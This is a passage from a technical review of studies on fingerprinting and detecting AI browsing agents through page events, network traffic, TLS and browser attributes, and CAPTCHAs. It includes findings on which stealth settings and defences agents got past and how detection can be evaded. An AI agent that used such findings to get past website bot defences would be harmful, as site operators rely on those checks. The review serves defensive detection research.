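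Seed 2.0 Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but among the hardest to flag as unknown when it had not. Its AUROC for unknown-model detection was 0.47 on 2WikiMultiHop, 0.46 on DeepShop and 0.38 on WebShop. An AUROC of 0.38 means that when a Seed session was paired at random with a session from a model in the training set, the classifier rated the Seed session as more familiar about 62% of the time.

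The way decision trees work may explain this. A tree might learn that any session with an average pause above 10 seconds belongs to the slowest known model. It would then attribute a new model that pauses for 30 seconds to that known model, possibly with very high confidence. Very unusual behaviour that helps the classifier identify a known model could therefore lead it to misidentify a new one. A method that measured the distance between a new session and all the known ones might handle such cases better.

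An AUROC of 0.60 is too low for a site to act on a single visit. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a site notices unfamiliar sessions, collects data on the new model and adds it to the classifier. This would still produce many false alarms, but a site could reduce them by looking for a group of similar sessions.

### Capability and unfinished tasks

The classifier's F1 for each model on FRAMES had almost no relationship with the share of questions that model answered correctly (a correlation of 0.14), which suggests that the classifier was not just sorting models by how good they are at the task. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90.

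With only 14 models, this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 in a sample that small is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.6.

Failure could still help identify particular models. UI-TARS answered only 10 of the 75 test questions and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 17, whereas GPT-5.4 answered all of them. An agent that wanders until it reaches the limit will produce a long session with many events, and the features include both the session's duration and its number of events. Few people would keep using an agent that fails on most of its tasks, so the high scores for some of the weaker models may matter little in practice.

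### Evidence from text and code

The models in the previous experiment date from the first months of 2026 or earlier. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers gave each model six short programming exercises and recorded whether it tested its changes, how it reacted to a failed test and what it did when a test contradicted the instructions. In three coding harnesses, their classifiers identified the right model for 91% to 99% of samples without using response times, so newer models evidently still have distinctive habits. But the researchers chose the exercises, and a website cannot choose what an ordinary visitor does. They also trained a separate classifier for each harness and did not test any on an unknown harness.

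Harnesses can also be distinctive in programming. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared older coding agents by the order in which they searched, read, edited and tested files. A classifier identified the agent from a new session 86% of the time, against 11% by chance, and it identified two of the more rigidly scripted harnesses almost perfectly. One small model, trained on sessions by Claude 3.7, behaved much more like Claude 3.7 than other models behaved like each other. If this is common, a classifier could mistake a model trained to imitate another for the one it imitates.

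The text an agent writes appears to depend less on the harness than its page events do. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, studied 15 models attacking decoy computer services that required them to write short documents such as risk assessments. A classifier given only this text identified the right model 45% of the time on one service and 54% on another. When the harness was new to the classifier, accuracy fell only to 41% and 51%. A harness usually passes on the model's words unchanged, but its own code determines how a requested click becomes page events. A website where agents post reviews or fill in long answers might therefore identify a model in an unfamiliar harness, although these accuracies are well below those for page events in a known harness.

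### Encrypted traffic

A website is only one of the places from which an observer can watch an agent. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, considered an eavesdropper on the connection between a user and an AI company, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. Encryption hides the messages from this observer but leaves the timing, direction and size of each packet visible. The researchers write the record as

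$$T = \langle (t_i, d_i, s_i) \rangle_{i=1}^{n}$$

where packet $i$ arrives at time $t_i$, has a size of $s_i$ bytes and travels to the user if $d_i = -1$ or from the user if $d_i = 1$. Their system, AgentPrint, divides this record into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and gives the counts to a neural network.

The agents in this study were GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users customise for particular jobs. Different jobs produce different traffic. For example, an agent that makes an image sends some text, pauses and then transfers a large file. AgentPrint distinguished 50 GPTs with a macro-F1 of 0.87, and the median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents it had not been trained on. It identifies the application rather than the underlying model, which many GPTs may share. AgentPrint lets an eavesdropper find out which tool a known person is using,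 whereas the method in Known By Their Actions lets a website find out which model is driving an agent whose user may be anonymous.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to infer people's occupations from the set of agents they used. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, the correct category, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 74% of the time. The figure for 49 real people was 69%, but this was based on which agents they preferred, not on traffic intercepted over a long period. Browsing agents may leak similar information. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cites PersonaFingerprint, a study in which encrypted traffic from language models browsing the web revealed broad types of user.

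### Lessons from website fingerprinting

Both lines of work resemble an older attack called website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper uses packet timing and direction to work out which site someone is visiting. Most research on this attack concerns Tor, which hides a user's destination by sending traffic through three relays. Researchers have argued for years about whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, and several of their objections apply to agent fingerprinting too.

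One objection to website fingerprinting experiments is that real users visit sites outside the training data. *k-fingerprinting* (2015) addressed this by testing its method on 101,130 websites. The equivalent test for agents is still tiny, since Lugoloobi and colleagues tested their classifier on one unknown model at a time.

Another is that clean laboratory recordings lack the variation of real traffic. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, addressed this by mixing their own visits to chosen pages with the traffic of real Tor users, which they recorded without addresses or destinations. The best attack found 92.2% of the visits to the chosen pages, with a precision of 95.6%. Classifiers that ignored timing were more robust to changes in network conditions. Ignoring timing might also help to identify agents when the servers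 or the network change, although timing transferred better than actions in the one test of different inference engines.

The precision figure assumes that about one visit in 11 is to a chosen page. If nearly all the errors came from other pages, the attack wrongly flagged about 0.4% of visits to them. If only one visit in 1,001 were to a chosen page, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%. The same calculation applies to a site looking for a rare model among its visitors, and the classifiers for agents make far more errors than this attack.

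## Experiments on whether the automation software or the model leaves the signal

A behavioural fingerprint could come from an agent's language model or from the software that carries out its actions. The difference matters to a website because a fingerprint of the software would also match ordinary scripts that use it, and could disappear when a developer rewrites the software. A fingerprint of the model might still work when the model is used in other products.

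In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues concluded that automation software makes agents detectable, because their detector recognised how Playwright produces events rather than how a language model reasons. Their results support part of this conclusion, but the cause is hard to isolate because the data came from three very different sources.

### Where the sessions came from

The agent data consisted of 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright. The ten tasks included filling in a form, searching Google, following links on Wikipedia, logging in to a test site, and dragging and dropping an item. The team logged the DOM events in each session.

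The human data came from CaptchaSolve30k, CapyCap's public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs. The CAPTCHAs were short mouse games called Sheep Herding, Thread the Needle and Polygon Stacking. The games recorded the pointer's position and the state of the mouse button 240 times a second, but did not log DOM events. Choudhary and colleagues inferred from these records when each person had pressed and released the button, and resampled the pointer paths to 60 points a second.

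The team generated 5,000 artificial bot sessions by drawing each feature from a normal distribution, so no bots visited a page. About a third of the sessions represented headless bots that produced no mouse, keyboard or scroll events. The rest represented simple scripts and more sophisticated bots that imitated people. For example, the mouse button stayed down for an average of 50 milliseconds for the simple scripts and 85 for the sophisticated bots, compared with 110 for people.

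Each session had 17 numerical features and seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the visitor had pressed any keys. Each numerical feature also had a marker showing whether the session contained enough data to calculate it. For the main experiments, the team used 1,025 sessions of each type and set aside about 154 of each for testing.

### What two-class detectors did with agents

The team first trained four detectors on only people and artificial bots, then gave them the agent sessions. Two were neural networks, a basic type called a multilayer perceptron and one designed for tables of data called SAINT. The other two, XGBoost and a random forest, each combine many decision trees.

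| Detector | Agents labelled human | Agents labelled bot | Average probability assigned to "bot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 39.1% | 60.9% | 0.63 |
| SAINT | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

The problem disappeared when the team added agents as a third class. They trained three types of classifier ten times each, and all 30 classifiers had an F1 of 1.000 for agents. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.990 to 0.996, and the only errors were confusions between people and bots.

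Choudhary and colleagues call the gap architectural because two labels cannot represent three kinds of visitor. But the three-class detectors also trained on about 700 agent sessions, while the two-class detectors trained on none. The team acknowledges in a footnote that a two-class detector trained on agents labelled as bots would classify them as bots. For a site that only needs to know whether a visitor is a person, the missing examples are therefore a more likely cause of the gap than the missing label. The third label is useful to a site that wants to treat agents differently from other bots.

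The team lists the two-class gap among the results that do not depend on the simulated bots. This is hard to accept, since the detectors were trained on those simulations as examples of bots. The agent's clicks took less than 2 milliseconds, so they resembled neither the human clicks nor the simulated ones. A classifier can label such an unfamiliar case as either human or bot, which would explain why four detectors trained on the same data missed between 0% and 39% of the agents. If the training data had included real Playwright scripts, all four might have caught most of the agents.

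The team also dismisses XGBoost's perfect result as a coincidence, because it relied on missing scroll events and missing pointer movement before clicks. Yet the team explains the success of the three-class detectors in much the same way, saying that Playwright does not produce the stream of events that a physical mouse does. If those absences reliably indicate automation, XGBoost learned a valid signal without being trained on any agents.

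### How few features were enough

To find the smallest useful set of features, the team trained a classifier on every combination of one to five of the 17 numerical features:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\binom{17}{k} = 9{,}401$$

| Features | Combinations tested | Combinations that found every agent | Best macro-F1 of any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 136 | 4 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 680 | 51 | 0.974 |
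| 4 | 2,380 | 309 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 6,188 | 1,168 | 0.991 |

The straightness of the pointer's path was the only feature that found every agent by itself, but it did so only because the classifier labelled every session an agent. Recall for agents was therefore 1, but precision was only 1/3. The resulting F1 was 0.5 for agents and 0 for the other two classes, for a macro-F1 of 0.17.

Two features were enough for a working detector. A detector using the rate of mousemove events and the standard deviation of click durations found every agent and wrongly labelled no other session as one. Its macro-F1 was only 0.904 because it still confused people with bots. A detector using the mousemove rate and the share of clicks that came just after a sudden pointer jump also found every agent, with a precision of 0.994 and a macro-F1 of 0.926.

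The "two features" classifiers may have used more than two, because the paper says in one place that the search excluded the seven yes-or-no features and in another that every classifier received them. The team also ranked the combinations by their scores on the test data, which tends to slightly inflate the top scores. With about 462 test sessions, the difference between 0.987 and 0.991 amounts to roughly two sessions.

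The team had expected agents to produce pointer jumps, and an appendix still describes a jump followed by a click as typical of automation, but the feature that counts jumps was zero in all 1,025 agent sessions. The definition may be responsible, because it included only movements of more than 100 pixels in less than 50 milliseconds. If Playwright places the pointer on a button 700 pixels away, 4 seconds after the pointer last moved, the movement does not count as a jump because the two recorded positions are too far apart in time. A value of zero is therefore compatible with the single mousemove before each click that Wang and colleagues recorded.

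### Features meant to capture the model's pauses

The team designed four features to capture the agent's pauses for the model and the bursts of actions between them: the time before the first action, the variance of the gaps between actions, the share of gaps longer than one second, and the share shorter than one second. If $g_1,\dots,g_n$ are the gaps in seconds, the last two are

$$\beta = \frac{\text{number of } g_i > 1}{n}, \qquad r_{\text{burst}} = \frac{\text{number of } g_i < 1}{n}$$

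For gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 5, 0.1, 0.1 and 6 seconds, $\beta$ is 2/6 and $r_{\text{burst}}$ is 4/6. The two add up to 1 unless a gap lasts exactly one second, so $r_{\text{burst}}$ contains no new information.

The team then started with all 17 features and repeatedly removed the one whose loss hurt detection least. All four pause features were gone by the tenth removal, and the classifier still found every agent. It began to miss agents only when the mousemove rate was the sole remaining feature, at which point it found 70% of the ordinary ones. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from this that the signal comes from the software.

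The test shows that a detector can work without the pause features, but not that they are uninformative. If two features can each separate agents from everyone else, this procedure will discard one of them. A classifier trained on the pause features alone would be a better test. The team must have trained one, since it is among the 2,380 combinations of four features, but the paper does not report its result.

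The mousemove rate also depends on the model as well as the software, because it is the number of events divided by the length of the session. Suppose an agent makes ten clicks in a minute, with one mousemove for each, and spends 50 of the 60 seconds waiting for the model. Its rate is 10/60, or 0.17 events a second. Without the waiting, it would be six times higher, at 1 a second. The team puts the human average at about 15 a second, so the software would make the agent unusual even without the model's pauses.

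Playwright's default settings could produce both features in the first pair. According to Playwright's *Mouse* documentation, a movement sends a single mousemove event at the destination, and a click has no delay between pressing and releasing the button. The page would receive these events whichever model chose the click, unless the harness's developer had changed the settings.

The evidence from wheel events is weaker. The team counts their absence as part of Playwright's signature, but Playwright has a command that sends them. The team's list of logged events includes scroll but not wheel, so the recorder may not have captured wheel events at all.

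### Agents or recordings

Every human session came from the games' position log, and every agent session from the DOM event log. A classifier could therefore have learned to tell the two kinds of recording apart. A browser sends mousemove events when the pointer moves, whereas the games stored a position at regular intervals even if the pointer was still. The mousemove rate for people depends partly on how the team converted the logged positions into events.

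The tasks also affect this feature. A person using a mouse to herd sheep on screen has to keep moving it, while a person reading Wikipedia may not touch the mouse for a minute. The study does not show how many ordinary readers the detector would mistake for agents.

Click duration is more convincing. The games took a reading about every 4 milliseconds, so rounding cannot explain the difference between a human click of about 110 milliseconds and an agent's click of less than 2. Playing games may still have lengthened the human clicks, since some games require holding the button down.

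Choudhary and colleagues recognised that the tasks left the human sessions with no typing, scrolling or changes of page, so a detector could have succeeded by labelling anyone who typed as an agent. To check this, they removed the features for typing, scrolling and gaps between actions, and then the yes-or-no features. With the nine remaining features, two types of classifier still had an F1 of 1.000 for agents.

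This shows that the detector did not depend on typing speed or the presence of keyboard events. The recording method could still have had an effect, because the nine remaining features came from two different kinds of log. Some of these features could also reflect the task. One measures how much the gaps between events of all types vary, so an agent's keystrokes still affect it.

A simple control would be to record people doing the same ten tasks with the same event log used for the agent. If the detector labelled them human, the recording method could not explain the result. Wang and colleagues recorded people and agents with one script on the same pages and also found that agents lacked the continuous pointer movement of people. The software's events therefore probably do differ from people's, but this does not confirm that the pairs of features Choudhary and colleagues found would work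 as well on a normal website.

### Simulated bots and a single agent

A Playwright script with no language model would send the same default events as the agent, one mousemove and an almost instant click. The simulated scripts behaved differently, which made them easy to tell from agents. On a real site, the detector might label many ordinary scripts as AI agents. Xu and Li's weaker classifiers made this kind of error with real bots.

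The team reports 22,990 predictions without a missed agent, but these came from scoring the same 2,299 sessions ten times. Those sessions included all 1,025 unmodified ones, most of which appear to have been in the training data each time. Over ten random splits, about 820 of the unmodified sessions would have been in a test set at least once. If those 820 sessions were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%. They were not really independent, since they came from one model repeating ten tasks.

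Choudhary and colleagues used only one model and one automation framework, so they could not change either and observe the effect. They expect the result to extend to other tools that control the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, but they did not test any. They give Browser Use as an example of an agent built on Playwright, although its developers had replaced Playwright with direct use of the protocol almost a year earlier, as they announced in *We switched from Playwright to CDP* (2025). The switch does not contradict the prediction, because Playwright controls Chrome through the same protocol.

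Two agents that share a protocol can still behave differently. Wang and colleagues traced the typing speeds of Skyvern and Browser Use to delays that each developer had chosen in the source code. The team expects its detector to fail on agents that send their input through the operating system, as some computer-use agents do.

### Why the model can leave a signal too

Identifying a model from its behaviour would be impossible if all the signal came from the software, yet Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguished 14 models in the same harness. The two findings are compatible because the studies asked their classifiers to separate different groups. An example with invented numbers shows how:

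| Visitor | How long the mouse button stays down | Usual pause before an action |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 to 140 milliseconds | 1 to 10 seconds |
| Agent using model A | 1 millisecond | 4 seconds |
| Agent using model B | 1 millisecond | 6 seconds |

Click duration separates both agents from the person but cannot distinguish the models, because the same software makes the click. The pause distinguishes the models, but both averages lie within the human range. A classifier trained to find agents would therefore rely on click duration, while one trained to identify models would rely on pauses. Choudhary and colleagues had sessions from only one model, so their training data gave no advantage to features that vary between models.

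Differences in the software can also identify an agent when the model is the same. Kang and colleagues' classifier distinguished the three agents they ran on one model, although it used network evidence as well as behaviour.

Lugoloobi and colleagues describe the fingerprint as an interaction between model and harness, because a classifier trained in one harness failed in another. The harness determines which actions the model can take, and the model's habits affect how it uses them, so the same habit can produce different events in different harnesses.

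### When the software changes

A signal that comes from default settings may last only as long as those settings do. Choudhary and colleagues ran a limited test of this with 1,274 sessions in which they made the pointer's path more human-like and, in many cases, changed the timing of actions. Their detectors found all of them. Because some of these sessions also had no waits for the model, this result is better evidence that detection did not depend on the model's pauses than the result of removing the pause features.

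The team explains that human-like paths did not change how Playwright delivered the final click or the scrolling. But the two features left after elimination measure neither directly, and more human-like movement and click timing should have made both features less useful. The difference in recording methods is another possible explanation. The agent's event log recorded the modified sessions, so a classifier that had learned to recognise that log would also have detected all of them.

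In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026), Nilforushan and colleagues found that an agent remained detectable when it altered only its browser or only its behaviour, but passed every detector they tested when it altered both. The timing between actions remained a possible signal for defenders.

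## Experiments combining network, browser and device evidence

A site has a visitor's network address, TLS handshake and browser attributes within moments of the first request, while evidence about typing and pointing builds up over the visit. Two studies that first appeared in June 2026 measured how much this early evidence reveals about browsing agents. Fayolle and colleagues collected no behavioural data, while Kang and colleagues combined network evidence with behaviour.

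### Twelve tools on ten honey sites

Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, Fayolle's team sent 12 tools to ten honey sites, one with no protection and nine with at least one bot defence. Three of the tools were HTTP scrapers (cURL, wget and Scrapy) and three were automation frameworks (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer). The other six were agents: Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern, Browser Use, OpenClaw and Crawl4AI. OpenClaw is open source, runs on the user's computer and can also control files and applications. Crawl4AI uses a language model to extract content from pages and is closer to a scripted crawler than the other five are.

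ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, Browser Use ran both in the cloud and locally, and the other agents ran on two of the team's Linux computers. The researchers also made 40 visits themselves on the same two computers.

Every page had a short form and an identifier that changed each time the page loaded. A visit succeeded only if the visitor submitted the form with the current identifier, so an agent could not rely on a stored copy of the page. Crawl4AI only had to return the identifier. The team started 1,449 visits and obtained usable records of 1,383.

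### The V-score

Fayolle and colleagues needed a measure of how well one attribute value identifies one tool, which entropy does not provide. Their V-score multiplies two quantities. For attribute $A$, value $v$ and tool $t$,

$$V(A,v,t) = P(A=v \mid t)\,\bigl(1 - P(A=v \mid t' \neq t)\bigr)$$

where $t'$ stands for the other tools. The first factor is high if the tool nearly always reports the value, and the second is high if the others seldom do.

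ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels on every visit, and no other tool did. Its V-score for that value is therefore $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$. Claude for Chrome reported 1920 by 1080 on every visit, but about 63% of the other visits had the same value, so its V-score is $1 \times (1 - 0.63) = 0.37$.

A tool can also have several unique values. Puppeteer's version of Chromium produced four JA4 codes that no other tool shared. The most common code appeared in 46% of Puppeteer's connections, so its V-score was only 0.46. The team therefore also calculated an A-score, the sum of the V-scores of all the values a tool reports for an attribute. Puppeteer's A-score for JA4 was 1.00.

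A high V-score does not guarantee that a site can act on the value. In the earlier example, the value appears in 90% of the product's sessions and 1 in 1,000 other visits, which gives a V-score of 0.899. If the value were a hundred times rarer in other visits, the V-score would barely change, to 0.900. But on a site where the product makes up one visit in 1,000, the product's share of visits with the value would rise from about 47% to about 99%. The ratio of the value's frequency in the product's sessions to its frequency in other visits captures this difference.

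The score also pools all the other tools. If an agent always shared a value with the 40 human visits but with none of the 1,300 or so others, its V-score would be about 0.97, although the value could not distinguish the agent from a person. The TLS results show a similar problem. Claude for Chrome had an A-score of 0.86 for JA4, yet human visits in Chrome produced all three of the extension's JA4 codes.

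### Accuracy by layer

The team then trained classifiers on the visits, leaving out the scrapers. They used 80% of the visits for training and 20% for testing in each of ten random splits. The table shows the average results for a random forest.

| Evidence | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and network provider | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| TLS fingerprint (JA4) | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| IP and TLS | 0.81 | 0.79 |
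| Browser fingerprint, including HTTP headers | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| All of these | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With about 274 test visits in each split, an accuracy of 0.93 means roughly 19 errors and 0.99 means about two. The browser classifier confused only two modes of the same product, Browser Use's ordinary cloud service and its stealth mode, which had nearly identical browser fingerprints. The two modes connected from different kinds of network, so adding the IP address separated them. Most of the gain from 0.93 to 0.99 therefore came from telling these two modes apart, which few websites would need to do.

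The scores are weak evidence about false alarms because a test set contained only about eight human visits, all from the same two computers as the training data. Half the human visits used Firefox, whereas every agent used Chrome, Chromium or Edge, so the browser alone distinguished those visits from the agents' visits. Only the 20 human visits in Chrome help show whether a site can distinguish a person from an agent in the same browser.

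### Why cloud agents are easier to identify

A cloud provider usually runs many copies of one environment, so its agent looks much the same on every visit. All recorded ChatGPT Agent connections had the same JA4 code, which no other tool had. Skyvern was the only tool to use Microsoft Edge, and it nearly always reported 32 processor cores. The classifier identified all the cloud agents without error when it combined IP and TLS evidence.

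The local agents and human visitors in this experiment all used the same network and computers, and the classifier confused them when it had only IP and TLS evidence. On a real site, each customer's local agent would connect from a different home or office. A classifier might then do even worse with network evidence because it could not learn the addresses in advance.

The team also used a commercial service, IPLocate, to label addresses that belonged to hosting companies or had a record of abuse.

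| Cloud agent | Networks used | Share of addresses labelled as hosting |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 1 | 88% |
| Skyvern | 34 | 1% |
| Browser Use | 35 | 2% |
| Browser Use, stealth mode | 3 | 98% |

A site could not have caught Skyvern or the ordinary Browser Use service by blocking data centres alone, but it could have recognised them from their browsers. Even Browser Use's cloud, which reported anywhere from 2 to 64 processor cores, almost always returned "denied" for most permission queries, such as camera access.

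### When stealth settings backfire

Crawl4AI and Browser Use both offer settings meant to make them harder to detect, but these settings often made detection more likely. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, let both tools through in their ordinary modes but blocked them in stealth mode.

For Crawl4AI, the likely reason is inconsistency. In stealth mode, it sent User-Agent headers that did not match the browser, including one that named Windows and Chrome 95 when the tool was running Chromium 145 on Linux. It also presented its visits as coming from outside websites and reported its notification permission as "default", a non-standard value for that setting. Each change created another possible contradiction, as with the altered browsers in earlier research.

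Browser Use's two cloud modes had almost the same browser fingerprint, but stealth mode used the data-centre addresses in the table above. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether this was deliberate or a configuration error. If it was an error, the company could fix it without changing the browser.

Stealth mode was not always worse, since Cloudflare's free bot controls stopped Crawl4AI in its ordinary mode but not in its stealth mode. The evidence also comes from only two products. OpenClaw's source code mentions reducing signs of automation, but the agent has no mode without these measures for comparison.

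### Which defences stopped which visitors

Fayolle and colleagues tested 16 agent configurations, each pairing an agent with a particular model or mode. The table shows how many tools and configurations each defence stopped. These counts include two Skyvern configurations that ran out of time.

| Defence | Scrapers stopped, of 3 | Frameworks stopped, of 3 | Agent configurations stopped, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
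| robots.txt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User-Agent filter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Prosopo, an interactive CAPTCHA | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Anubis, which sets the browser a calculation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's CAPTCHA alternative | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cloudflare's free bot controls | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| robots.txt, filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's controls | 3 | 3 | 6 |

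The human visitors passed every defence. So did OpenClaw with either of two Claude models, and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5.

Anubis is designed to make mass crawling take more computing power by having each visitor run a script that does a calculation. It stopped only visitors that could not run the script, which an agent in a real browser can do. The first combination stopped no more agent configurations than Prosopo alone, so the three other defences added protection only against simpler bots that Prosopo also stopped.

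Cloudflare's free controls let all three scrapers through, although the scrapers named themselves in their User-Agent headers. The team attributes this to the scrapers connecting from a university, because the controls act on traffic from known data centres. The controls might stop the same scrapers if they connected from a cloud provider.

Some tools were stopped for reasons other than detection. Scrapy stopped because it obeys robots.txt by default. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, in line with the model's safety rules, and the team recorded these refusals as blocks. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the CAPTCHA page repeatedly until it ran out of time. A new model with different rules or better aim could change these results even if the defence stayed the same.

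The team also left its sites open to uninvited visitors for about three months in total, before and after the experiment. None of these visitors was a clear match for any of the agents, according to the team's classifiers. Most of the traffic came from search engines, AI crawlers and security scanners that did not run scripts.

### A site with seven small tasks

Kang and colleagues examined six agents. Browser Use, Skyvern and Microsoft's open-source AutoGen framework ran on GPT-5-mini. The other three were an OpenAI agent that they call Operator and agents built on Anthropic's and Google's computer-use models, which they call Claude and Gemini. Each agent made 30 visits, and so did each of three traditional crawlers. Thirty people also made one visit each, all on one researcher's laptop.

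The site had seven pages. Three asked for an email address, and on one of these the button did nothing. The other four had a button at the bottom of a scrolling panel, a button that appeared only when the pointer was over its panel, a quiz whose hidden labels contradicted the visible answers, and a confirmation that took 1.5 to 3 seconds to appear. The prompt told agents to visit the pages in order, do one short, natural thing on each and move on. This makes the sessions easy to compare, but less like ordinary browsing than sessions spent booking a flight or shopping.

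The team calculated 9 timing features, 29 from TLS and HTTP/2 connections, 35 from HTTP headers and 108 from behaviour. In each round, the classifier trained on 29 visits from each class and labelled the remaining one. No test participant therefore appeared in the training data, which makes this a stricter test of performance on new people than a random split of repeated sessions.

| Visitor | F1, HTTP headers | F1, TLS and HTTP/2 | F1, behaviour | F1, all features |
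|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Browser Use | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Claude | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Operator | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Skyvern | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Overall accuracy was 82% with HTTP headers, 75% with TLS and HTTP/2, 88% with behaviour and 97% with everything combined. The crawlers were trivial to identify from their network traffic. They ran no scripts, so the team left them out of the behaviour and combined tests.

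The perfect combined score for people is based on 30 visits, and a true error rate of nearly 10% could still produce no errors in a sample that small. People may also have been easier to recognise from their headers and connections because they all used one laptop instead of their own devices.

### A timing score that is too good

Timing features alone identified every class with 100% accuracy, which was better than using all the features together. AutoGen and Skyvern left long gaps between requests, while Claude and Gemini left short ones. Browser Use's request rate was closer to Operator's than to those of the other two agents that ran on GPT-5-mini. This suggests that the harness, as well as the model, affects timing.

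The perfect score probably has another cause, which is how Kang and colleagues calculated one timing feature. They pooled all the visits by the same agent before calculating the coefficient of variation of the request rate (its standard deviation divided by its mean). If every AutoGen visit then received one value and every Claude visit another, the classifier could have identified the agent from that value alone. A website could not calculate this feature for an unknown visitor, because it would first have to know which other visits came from the same agent.

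The team's test of early identification fits this explanation. When the classifier had only the first few requests of each visit, the timing features gave a macro-F1 near zero, worse than guessing. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to too few requests for a stable estimate, which may also contribute. With all the features, macro-F1 passed 0.60 after three requests. The 97% figure includes the timing features, so it may be inflated too.

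### Reading the network evidence

Claude and Gemini had nearly identical headers and TLS fingerprints, and Kang and colleagues infer that the two share a back-end system. A simpler explanation is that developers connect both models to a browser they provide themselves, so the shared fingerprint came from the researchers' browser. If so, the high behavioural scores for these two agents are evidence that different models can be recognised by their behaviour even in similar software, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found with 14 models.

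JA4 codes beginning t13d2812h2 more likely come from OpenAI's cloud software than from Firefox, which would make them a better sign of the product than Kang and colleagues supposed. Kang and colleagues found such codes in 39% of Operator's HTTP/2 sessions and concluded that Operator sometimes used Firefox. They read 28 as the number of extensions, but it is the number of cipher suites. Fayolle and colleagues recorded the same opening in every JA4 code from ChatGPT Agent, which was using Chromium, while their copies of Firefox produced codes beginning t13d1717h2. Operator and ChatGPT Agent also both sent headers with signatures.

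Skyvern's fingerprint is less distinctive than Kang and colleagues suggest. They call it uniquely identifiable, partly because it usually had 17 TLS extensions when other agents had 16. Fayolle's team traced the extra extension to a standard feature that browsers use to resume an earlier encrypted session. Skyvern may resume sessions more often than other agents, but a person who returns to a site in Chrome can trigger the same extension.

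Kang and colleagues also found that nearly every page request from an agent listed its headers in a new order. They suggest that the agents rearrange headers to suit the task, but the browser writes the headers, not the language model. The recording software may be responsible, because it was written in Go, whose standard way of storing headers does not keep their order.

Some header evidence is more convincing. Every request from Claude and Gemini contained a header identifying the browser as headless Chrome. AutoGen's User-Agent header usually identified it as Microsoft Edge, while another header identified it as headless Chrome. All of Browser Use's requests broke the rules for Sec-Fetch headers described earlier. These signs depend on how the researchers launched each browser, so the same agent running in an ordinary window might not produce them.

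### How much browser fingerprints reveal

Fayolle's browser classifier had an F1 of 0.93, compared with about 0.80 for the agents in the FP-Agent study by Wang and colleagues. The studies tested different agents, which explains part of the gap. Three of Wang's seven agents shared a fingerprint on one MacBook, while Fayolle's study included more cloud agents and modified browsers, which are easier to tell apart.

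That cannot be the whole explanation, because Fayolle's team also ran Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and Browser Use on the same computers in the same version of Chrome. Browser Use stood out because it denied most permissions, as it did in the cloud. Claude and OpenClaw are harder to explain because they had the same User-Agent, screen size and number of cores. For both, cookie handling had the highest V-score of the five attributes that the paper lists for every tool.

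OpenClaw kept the same cookie across visits. Claude's cookie also appeared in human visits, because the extension ran in a browser that the researchers used themselves. A classifier with access to the cookies could therefore have recognised these particular browser profiles instead of the products, and another customer's copy of Claude would have a different cookie. Fayolle and colleagues collected cookies with their script but do not state how the classifier treated them.

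The human visits raise a similar problem. The screen size that best characterised them was 2560 by 1440, while Claude always reported 1920 by 1080. An extension does not set the user's screen size, so the difference probably comes from the monitor. The students in the FP-Agent study also used different computers from the agents.

Results also depend on the product's version and configuration. "Claude" was a browser extension in two of the studies and a model controlling headless Chrome in Kang's. Browser Use was also headless in Kang's study, but Fayolle's local copy ran in an ordinary Chrome window. A headless browser is easy to recognise from its headers, but detecting one doesn't show that a site could detect an extension in a customer's own browser.

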